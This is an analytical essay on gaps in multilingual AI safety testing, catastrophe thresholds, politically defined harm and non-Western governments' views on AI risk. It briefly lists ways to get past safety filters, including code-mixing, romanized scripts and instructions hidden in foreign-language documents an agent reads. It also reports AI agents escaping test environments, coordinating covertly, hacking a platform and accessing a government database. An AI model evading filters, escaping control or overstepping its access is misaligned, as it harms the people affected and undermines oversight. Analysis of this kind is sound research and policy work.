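The best general account of language coverage in tests for the gravest hazards comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes tests for advanced hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as especially concentrated in English. It adds that developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and then only in a handful that have plenty of data. It does not count the tests or name the developers, but the Forum's members know their own unpublished work and have no obvious reason to understate their coverage.

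Anthropic's card fits this description. It names no test language for its hacking evaluations or virology tasks. The single prompts in seven languages may well include requests about weapons, since Anthropic's longer conversations do. But these prompts test whether a model refuses, and a model can refuse a request it is able to fulfil.

English is probably enough for some capability tests. In ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, a model receives source code with a known flaw and has to break into the program. A checker then confirms that it has read a secret file. Translating the instructions into Hausa would not change the program or the flaw, and testers looking for the upper limit of a model's ability have good reason to use the language in which it performs best. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that some technical knowledge exists mainly in literature in other languages, so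 a model might reveal more when prompted in those languages, and English tests would then understate the danger.

It is harder to measure how much a model helps an attacker when testing in only one language. Testers use the word "uplift" for the difference between what someone can do with the model and without it. Someone who reads only Hausa can find much less through a search engine than someone who reads English, so the same answer from a model may give the Hausa reader more uplift. The Forum therefore recommends a separate search baseline for each language. It also notes that an answer that seems low-risk in one country may be useful to an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials. This complicates the claim that dangerous knowledge works the same everywhere, because the help a model adds may vary by place even when the recipe does not.

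The case for testing in more languages is strongest for safeguards. Fable 5.1 screens for harmful hacking in two stages. A probe examines the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to hacking, then a second AI model helps decide whether to block the conversation. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get past these safeguards, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts. Neither found a way to make Fable 5.1 produce a working attack by itself. The card doesn't list the languages they used. If all the prompts were in English, the results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a request that mixes English with Swahili, or one in Arabic written in Latin letters.

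The Frontier Model Forum lists both tricks among the ways to get around a filter, along with plain translation into a low-resource language and instructions hidden in a foreign-language document that an AI agent reads. It also warns that a failure in another language could come from the model, its filters or both. Testers have to examine the model and filters separately to know what to fix.

Public documents don't show how much of this testing already happens. According to the Forum, developers increasingly keep their weapons and hacking tests private, because the questions can contain dangerous details and a model that has seen them in training will score too well. Adding languages makes secrecy harder, because questions could leak through translators, translation software or annotation platforms. Export-control law may restrict who can see the questions in which country. There are also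 few people who are both fluent in a given language and expert in a field such as virology. Companies also withhold parts of their conclusions. For example, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has redactions.

The absence of Swahili results from a system card is weak evidence that nobody ran a test in Swahili, because a developer or an institute may have done so in secret. But a company could keep its prompts secret and still state that it tested its biology safeguards in 12 languages, name them and give a score for each. The Forum itself recommends reporting results by language and harm category and agreeing on common rules for disclosure. Until developers do this, an outsider can't tell whether a test was kept secret or never run.

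### Public benchmarks and the data behind them

Public benchmarks are easier to inspect. The Frontier Model Forum finds that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It cites only three sources for this, and one of them, the industry benchmark AILuminate, currently covers Chinese, French and English, with plans for Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. The comparison with 7,000 languages is also harsh, since about two dozen languages are the mother tongues of more than half the world's population. A benchmark with 20 well-chosen languages could serve most people, though it would not help those who speak none of them.

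Researchers outside the companies also lean towards English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at major conferences and workshops on language technology. The gap in attention between English and other languages grew over that period. Even languages with plenty of data received little attention, and papers seldom studied a language other than English on its own. Many of the papers on English did not state which language they had used. The system cards also tend to omit this, which makes a count of languages less certain than it looks.

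A count of languages can also overstate coverage, because a benchmark may list a language but contain very little data in it. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) compared the published descriptions of 20 datasets with the data that users can download. They audited each language in a dataset separately, with seven entries for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French.

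Swahili has more entries than French, but the researchers warn against reading this as better coverage. One Swahili resource contains 101,014 labelled posts merged from three collections already in the sample. One Hausa project lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that does not exist, and another describes 986 prompts but has released 300. Nearly all the text written by native speakers of Swahili and Hausa comes from Twitter, now X. None of the Hausa data uses Ajami, the Arabic-based script some people use to write the language.

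The range of harms is also narrower. Onuoha and colleagues looked for data on hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Native Hausa data consists largely of hate speech and offensive posts, and native Swahili data also includes political misinformation and incitement. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content that native speakers had written from scratch in either language. French has a purpose-built set of about 900 native prompts covering four of the six categories, with each harm labelled as global or local.

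Researchers can still test a model on these subjects in Swahili. One of the datasets contains about 1,100 Swahili prompts that native speakers translated and adapted, and its categories include self-harm and sexual content. Adapted prompts can show whether a model handles a known problem in a new language, but they are less likely to cover a local slang term for suicide or a form of abuse that the original writers had never heard of.

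The best-controlled comparison in the audit comes from one project that translated safety policies and conversations into both African languages, Swahili and Hausa, by the same process. On the project's translation-quality score, the Swahili policies reached 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37, which is below the project's minimum. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the process could produce good Hausa, at least for ordinary dialogue. This suggests that better translation and checking could close much of the gap. All the labelled multi-turn conversations in the sample for these two languages also come from this project, which generated them artificially.

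Onuoha and colleagues had only one person assess each entry, though they reviewed doubtful cases together. Their three languages can't represent the whole of Africa, and their categories left out fraud. An international exercise in which AI agents carried out tasks did include a fraud test in Swahili, and Kenyans wrote some of the test's scenarios. That test doesn't cover self-harm or hate speech, though a reader could easily mistake it for a general safety test of Swahili.

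The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for safety benchmarks, taking into account how much of each language appears in widely used datasets, whether popular benchmarks include it, and how well current models understand and write it. Adding the most ready languages first makes sense for a team with little money, but it favours languages that already have data.

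The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for a second group and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It also wants testers to try to get around safeguards in more languages than ordinary use would justify, since attackers can choose the language.

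## How laws, companies and governments define harm

Frontier developers watch for much the same catastrophes but disagree about how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. Some of their severity thresholds are sums of money, and the same sum is a much greater loss to a small economy than to a large one. Governments sometimes define harm without regard to its size, treating certain political statements as harmful in themselves.

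### How bad is catastrophic?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI uses the legal figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion and warns that the two documents may define catastrophe differently. The Preparedness Framework's figures may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

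Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once used figures similar to OpenAI's higher ones, but the version in force since July 2026 has none. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It covers legal definitions in a separate document. For new biological and chemical weapons, its standard is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't put a number on "severe" harm either. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for some hazards, including weapons attacks that could do "significant but not severe" harm.

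American state laws are more exact. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
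- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definition as California's law. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, a figure that is still quoted. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and its sponsor negotiated a compromise. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California also changed its figure, which was 100 people in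 an earlier draft that the California State Assembly analysed. The California law's findings don't explain why the number is now 50.

Companies influenced these laws as well as obeying them. GovAI describes the developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules.

Neither state's definition restricts where victims live, so as written, 51 deaths in Mombasa count as much as 51 in Los Angeles. The other requirements may matter more to poorer countries than the numerical thresholds do. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If such a tool gave bad advice and 60 patients died over a year, the toll would exceed 50, but the deaths would not come from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not among the three kinds of conduct.

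### The same loss in Kenya and in Britain

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) object to the companies' economic threshold by comparing how a $200 billion disaster would affect Kenya and Britain. The loss would be about 150% of Kenya's annual output of about $130 billion. It would exhaust the country's $10 billion in foreign reserves, put the currency at risk and probably require decades of international help. The same loss would be about 6% of Britain's annual output of about $3.6 trillion. Britain could spend its $175 billion in reserves, borrow the remaining $25 billion and expect insurers to cover much of the damage.

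A threshold in the hundreds of billions would therefore miss almost any economic disaster that an African country could survive. Ireri and colleagues instead propose a threshold of 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). They chose a loss that a country would probably recover from but that is large enough to exclude lesser harms, and they accept that the exact percentage is debatable.

The table applies the proposal to four countries. The American GDP figure is a round number.

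| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 122% | about 24,000% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 0.8% | 154% |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 0.03% | 5.6% |
| United States | about $30 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.003% | 0.7% |

The proposal would lower Kenya's threshold from the hundreds of billions of dollars implied by the companies' old figures to $6.5 billion. It would add nothing for Kenya beyond American law, whose $1 billion threshold is already well below 5% of Kenyan GDP. The 5% rule is stricter than the American threshold only in economies smaller than $20 billion. São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa, would gain a great deal, since a loss could exceed its whole yearly output without reaching $1 billion.

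Ireri and colleagues designed the rule for African evaluations. In large economies, it would set the threshold so high that a cyberattack costing the United States $1 trillion would not reach it. A developer could avoid this by setting the threshold at the fixed sum or 5% of GDP, whichever is lower. The threshold would then stay at $1 billion for the United States and Kenya and fall to $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe.

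That version has a drawback too. OpenAI set a high bar to keep attention on the worst risks, and $41 million is a modest sum for cybercrime. Romance fraud alone costs Britain about three times as much each year. But the rule would count a $41 million loss as a catastrophe only if it fell on a country for which that sum is 5% of GDP. Developers would have to consider more scenarios and know something about the payment systems and power grids of small states.

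Thresholds set as a share of national GDP also handle cross-border damage badly. If the failure of a shared payment network cost ten African countries 3% of GDP each, it would not reach the threshold in any of them, although the total could be many billions of dollars. A threshold set as a fixed sum avoids this problem. A share of GDP also does little to account for inequality within a country, because the losses from a fraud that ruined 100,000 poor households might be a tiny share of GDP.

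The African proposal sets a higher death threshold than the American laws. Ireri and colleagues use thousands of deaths or grave injuries over a period of months as their main threshold, but say that hundreds within weeks should also qualify. They drew on recent African atrocities, including the killing of hundreds of civilians in about a day at Axum in Ethiopia in 2020 and of between 150 and 2,000 people in five days at Baga in Nigeria. California's figure of 50 is far below most of these. Ireri and colleagues also require that the harm would not have happened without frontier AI, whereas the American laws require only a material contribution. A government that wanted the widest protection could combine California's lower death threshold with the GDP rule from Ireri and colleagues.

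### From a death toll to a test

No evaluation measures these thresholds directly, because testers can't release a pathogen to see whether it kills 50 people or crash a national payment system to add up the losses. The thresholds help determine which threat models are worth building, and testers then check whether an AI model has the abilities those threat models require.

Google describes the procedure most clearly. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, works out the minimum abilities the model would need, and sets a "critical capability level" there. It then tests how close a model is to that level. OpenAI likewise says that its evaluations measure "proxies" for risk and that experts weigh the scores together with other evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the Critical level for hacking by what a model can do to well-protected systems, without specifying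 a sum of money. The American laws require companies to publish their capability thresholds but let them choose what those thresholds are.

Changing the definition of severe harm would therefore not change any test score, but it could change which tests exist and how much ability a model needs before safeguards apply. OpenAI's upper hacking tiers refer to "hardened" (strongly defended) targets. Those are sensible targets if the harm has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, because systems that valuable usually have good protection. If a $6.5 billion loss in Kenya also counted, a developer would have to consider attacks on less well-defended systems, which a less capable model might be able to carry out.

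Ireri and colleagues give reasons why such failures could spread. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. An attack that a British hospital could withstand on backup power might close a clinic that has none, so the threat model differs between the two places even though the hazard is the same.

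This also limits what a new threshold can achieve by itself. If a developer adopted the 5% rule but still tested only against hardened American and European networks, the rule would change nothing in practice. Google's lower tier shows that companies can choose to add levels below catastrophe. So far it covers weapons and the early signs of a model escaping oversight, but not hacking.

### Political statements as a hazard

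China's compulsory test for public AI services is based on the state's list of 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". A standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns the list into test items in some detail.

A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The provider also needs a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from it. A third bank contains questions that the model should answer, including ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every question about China, and must give answers that the authorities find acceptable.

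The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models for almost the opposite fault. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluations of Chinese models' alignment with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. CAISI then compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate CCP narratives four times as often as the American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists censorship among the possible risks to developers, consumers and American national security. A later NIST evaluation gave a "CCP alignment score" to several models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

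Someone has to produce such a score by listing the Party narratives, deciding which are inaccurate, and writing questions that might elicit them. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) gives an example. Researchers asked a DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and it answered that there was no evidence the camps existed. That answer would probably count in the model's favour under the Chinese standard and against it in a test like CAISI's.

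The two governments' tests differ in their legal force and in whether they reward accuracy. China's is a condition of offering a service to the public, so it restricts what companies can release, whereas CAISI published a comparison and did not block any models. There is strong evidence that the camps existed, so a test that marks down a denial rewards accuracy, while a test that requires a denial rewards inaccuracy. But CAISI's choice of subject was political. A score for Chinese narratives does not measure how often a model repeats false claims from Washington, and a government worried about those claims would need different questions.

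States without a frontier developer have begun to write their own test questions. UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes how Estonian testers asked DeepSeek about Russia's war in Ukraine, including the atrocities at Bucha. The model acknowledged international concerns in vague terms and added, unprompted, that China had consistently supported peace. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports tests in several languages of China-linked models from ten companies, and finds that using the chatbots increases people's exposure to official Chinese narratives.

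These countries have a practical reason to test, because rules written for China affect users elsewhere. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same refusals and official answers as questions in Mandarin. The effect extends to questions unrelated to China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that when researchers asked about human rights, opposition movements or ethnic minorities in other countries, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about one in four. Sometimes the answer left out the other country altogether.

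### Would more national definitions mean more censorship?

These findings support a serious objection to giving more governments a say over what counts as harm. Developers train models to do well on the tests that matter to them. If a government can add "insulting the head of state" or "undermining national unity" to a required test, it can use a safety process to suppress criticism. Users may not notice, because the model doesn't produce the forbidden content, as Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) points out. One model often serves many countries, so a global test that combined every government's forbidden subjects could leave the model unable to discuss politics anywhere.

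Human-rights law offers one way to limit this. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on expression only if a law provides for them and they are necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals. A joint testing body could apply the same standard to proposed test items. It would accept a test for incitement to attack an ethnic group but reject one for criticism of a ruling party. However, governments that censor usually invoke national security, which the covenant lists as a valid ground. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. Applying the standard would require judges who don't answer to the government proposing the item, and it isn't obvious who would appoint them.

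Another reply is to report each country's results separately. A state could publish how models perform on its own questions without adding the results to a shared score or asking developers to change anything for users elsewhere. CAISI, Estonia and Sweden have already done roughly this. If the government also publishes the questions, readers can judge whether a low score reflects a dangerous model or an easily offended government. Separate reporting offers less protection when a state requires a good score for entry to its market. A developer might comply by building a local version, or it might train one model to satisfy the strictest customer, and the CEIAS findings show how widely the effects of that second choice can spread.

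A third reply is that the current definitions are already political. Legislators bargained over the number of deaths in the American laws. Those laws also exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a lawful American military operation that used a frontier model could kill any number of people abroad without meeting the definition. A country worried about AI in foreign armed forces might well call that a gap. OpenAI's manipulation category covers efforts to "undermine democratic processes", which are worth guarding against, but the choice is not neutral. The AI Action Plan called for tests of Chinese narratives and for NIST to remove misinformation from its risk-management guidance. Excluding other governments would leave these choices in place and give everyone else no say in them.

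This reply is right, but it doesn't make all political choices equally acceptable. Deciding whether 50 or 100 deaths make a catastrophe is different from deciding that nobody may mention a massacre. Most of the harms that non-frontier states might want to add, such as fraud or caste bias, involve identifiable victims. A useful check is to ask for the threat model behind each item, meaning who gets hurt, by whom, and by which steps. All three can be identified for a rumour that sets off attacks on a minority before an election, whereas a joke about a president harms only the president's reputation.

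The check won't settle every case, because a government could describe almost any protest as the first step towards violence, and some could point to real violence in their recent past. Testers would have to ask for evidence of the later steps, much as the British team used records of past frauds to decide what to test.

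## What governments and publics outside the frontier countries say they fear

Governments without a frontier developer worry mostly about false information, privacy, bias, cyberattacks and lost jobs, and about having no say over a technology they buy from abroad. They talk about AI often, but seldom about the catastrophic risks that can hold back a model's release. A few have begun to raise concerns about humans losing control of advanced models.

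Eight governments and two regional bodies make a useful, though not random, sample: Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, India, Pakistan, Brazil, Indonesia, Barbados, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They differ widely in income and politics. Their views appear in national strategies, which pass through several ministries and cover many subjects, and in speeches, which are short and vary in subject with the audience. A minister will talk more about weapons at the UN Security Council than at the opening of a technology park.

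### African strategies and speeches

The most systematic evidence comes from Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They added the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They read every document in full, rated it by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, and then sorted the speakers into three groups. "Development champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine large ambitions with some substantive discussion of risk.

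Development is the dominant concern almost everywhere. All 14 strategies got the top rating for it, as did the statements of every speaker except Morocco. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed this priority in 2026 when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Attention to safety varied much more. Six of the 14 strategies rated low on it, and only Morocco's and Nigeria's rated high.

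| | Attention to safety in the strategy | Attention to safety in statements | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |

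When African governments do name risks, they mostly name disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. They found little sustained attention to "structural" risks, which include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

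That second category combines worries that are better kept separate. Kenya's strategy treats "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as governance challenges. These are complaints about dependence and concentrated power, so Kenya has at least some structural concerns by the paper's definition. The narrower concern that a frontier model might escape control or help someone build a weapon is rare.

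Morocco is the main exception. Its tone is cautious in both kinds of document, and Iluobe and Selvan judge that it has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. But they don't quote the Moroccan passages, and their low-to-high ratings don't separate proximate from structural risks, so a reader can't tell whether Moroccan officials are worried about runaway models, biological weapons or something else.

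Nigeria and Ethiopia both scored higher for their strategies than for their speeches. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into categories, while its leaders talk more about growth. Strategies often describe institutions that a government has no means to build, as Iluobe and Selvan warn, so a high rating for a strategy may be weak evidence of what officials do.

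The 35 documents come from 11 speakers, about three each, so a single speech could change a rating. The collection covers only occasions when AI was a central subject, and it omits some material because of language and translation problems. The paper reports no check on whether a second reader would have given the same ratings. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the most engaged governments. The broad pattern would probably hold despite a fair amount of error, but the ranking of Morocco above Kenya might not.

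Disinformation comes up so often partly because politicians see such campaigns at first hand and are sometimes the targets. Segun and colleagues describe how altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. In Ghana, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence a presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts.

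### Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean

India's government names a wider range of hazards than most. The AI governance guidelines that its technology ministry issued in November 2025 cover malicious use, bias, poor transparency, systemic risks, threats to national security and loss of control. Its diplomats use more general terms. In *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025), a senior foreign ministry official asked for standards that address risks and build trust while making the benefits accessible to everyone.

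Pakistan's ministers talk mostly about war. In September 2025 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that autonomous munitions had reportedly been used for the first time between nuclear-armed states in the recent fighting with India, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* (2025). In November 2026 Pakistan's envoy insisted that decisions about nuclear weapons remain under human control, as Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reported. Pakistani ministers fear "compressed decision-making", in which a commander has minutes to act and relies on a machine to interpret the other side's movements. The emphasis on war is partly due to the venue, but neighbours with nuclear weapons also have more reason than most countries to worry about such rushed decisions.

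Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would ban autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. President Lula told the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. Indonesia's 2020 national strategy is largely a plan for using AI in areas such as health, education and food production. In January 2026, the Indonesian government temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

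ASEAN, whose member states have well over 600 million people, has issued guidance on generative AI that focuses on harms companies and consumers already face. It covers false answers, deepfakes, impersonation and fraud, intellectual property infringement, leaks of confidential data, and bias.

Regional documents provide context for Barbados. The Caribbean's AI task force, CAITF (2026), describes AI as spreading amid "profound structural asymmetry", with the benefits concentrated elsewhere. *Strengthening the artificial intelligence readiness of the Caribbean* (2025), from the UN's economic commission for the region (ECLAC), warns of disrupted job markets, the loss of cultural diversity, misinformation and surveillance. The region is also worried about military uses. ECLAC notes that the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration on autonomous weapons in 2023.

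In November 2026, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley and UN Secretary-General António Guterres hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. An interviewer there asked Mottley whether a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and argued that the power to stop the service should be a condition of the sale.

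Barbados's own regulators sounded calmer than Mottley. That same month, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (Joseph, 2026) reported that they had found no measurable evidence of systemic risk from AI to the financial system, though they wanted closer monitoring. The two positions are compatible, because Mottley was talking about an emergency that could happen and the regulators about risks they could measure at the time. Still, the fears Barbados reports depend heavily on which official is speaking.

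### The General Assembly of September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. The Security Council also held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

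Delegates had recent examples of loss of control to discuss. A UN scientific panel had just described how autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council's meeting, the prime minister of Australia, which has no frontier developer of its own, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

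Even so, most speakers from outside the frontier countries focused on their place in the AI economy. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collected statements from 11 countries. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo both warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to help write the rules, and tied this to the continent's critical minerals. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Mottley argued that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all.

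These governments disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a binding convention. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. His liability offer is nearly the opposite of Mottley's view that a developer should pay for the damage its agent does. A company could face both policies at once if it ran an agent from Argentina that caused losses at a bank in Barbados.

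Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, objected to the alarm about AI, saying that his country refuses to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". In the full text, published by Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), he compared AI to a knife, which can kill in the hands of an attacker and save a life in the hands of a surgeon. He attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. The knife comparison fits misuse well enough, but not an AI agent that leaves its test environment without anyone telling it to.

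A year earlier, Nigeria's speech had centred on access. According to the United Nations (2025), the country's priorities included closing the digital divide, and it wanted AI to stand for "Africa Included". The two speeches are consistent, because a government that mainly fears being left behind has reason to distrust warnings of danger if it expects them to lead to restrictions.

### Could slowing down become a way of shutting others out?

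Pakistan developed that suspicion into an argument. Ishaq Dar, its foreign minister, told the Security Council on 23 September that Pakistan takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) report the rest of the reasoning:

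1. Competition is driving a race that nobody can win safely, and no single company or country can manage the risks alone.
2. If a few actors set the pace while restrictions hold others back, the existing gaps between countries will widen.
3. A safety agenda could then become a strategy of technological exclusion.
4. Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so a handful of companies or capitals should not decide how to manage them.

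Unlike Shettima and Milei, Dar accepted the safety case in the first step of the argument. The second step needs more detail, because slowing the frontier and holding others back are different policies. If the leading developers stopped training larger models for a year, their rivals might narrow the gap. The gap would widen if the leaders kept working while export controls denied chips to everyone else, or if the leaders kept their strongest models for themselves and their allies.

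Anthropic already restricts its Mythos models to vetted users. This makes sense for a model that is very good at hacking, since attackers would want to use it. But defenders need such tools to find the holes in their own systems, and a bank in Karachi may be less likely to pass the vetting than one in New York. If so, restricting access could raise the risk for Pakistan even as it lowers global risk. A developer could address much of this complaint by publishing its vetting criteria and accepting applicants from more countries, without making the model public.

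Dar announced in the same speech that Pakistan was joining a Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a founding member, so his appeal for universal forums also suited China, which has frontier developers. Pakistan's interest in that partnership is a reason to read the speech carefully, but his argument still has to be judged on its merits.

Support for slowing down or controlling frontier AI extends beyond rich countries, as does opposition to it. Twenty-two leaders backed a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for testing before release and independent evaluation when it launched in September. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported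 that participants at the Bridgetown summit urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control.

### Fear of the model and fear of being left out

Many of these statements combine two complaints that call for different remedies. The first is about harms that a model causes or helps someone cause, such as deepfakes, fraud, biased answers, hacking and runaway agents, which testers can look for. The second is about who controls the technology and who profits from it, and covers unequal access, foreign ownership of data, and rules written elsewhere. Testing a model's answers would not detect these problems, and a perfectly safe model could make them worse if only a few countries had it.

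The distinction affects how far the statements can support an argument about testing. When the Congolese prime minister links AI to cobalt, she is asking for a share of the profits and perhaps reminding her audience that her country has something to bargain with. Her speech is relevant to testing because a country with no money or computing power for AI can't run its own tests, but it shouldn't be counted as a demand for different safety tests.

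Some fears concern both the models' behaviour and countries' exclusion or dependence. Guterres said in Bridgetown that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in languages ranging from African ones to Caribbean creoles. A speaker of Bajan Creole who gets worse medical advice than an English speaker is harmed by both exclusion and the model's error. Mottley's kill switch also involves both kinds of fear, since the model's behaviour would cause the emergency and dependence on a foreign supplier would leave her government unable to end it.

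### Do governments speak for their people?

In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Across the countries, a median of 34% said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

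Concern about AI does not always rise with a country's income. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, roughly the same share as in the United States, but only 16% were in South Korea, a rich country. Lula's talk of manipulation by billionaires may therefore reflect public feeling in Brazil better than a speech about growth alone would have.

The survey also found that 89% of adults in India and 74% in Indonesia trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with a median of 55%. These figures give the two governments a stronger claim to speak for their people on AI. But people can trust a government without sharing its view of the hazards, and many respondents knew little about AI. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with about half of Americans.

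Pew's main question doesn't show which hazards people would put first. A worker who fears for her job and one who fears an AI model escaping human control would both answer "more concerned than excited". The survey also left out Morocco, Pakistan and Barbados. To compare publics with their governments properly, pollsters would have to give people the same list of harms, from scams to engineered pandemics, and ask which ones they most want prevented.

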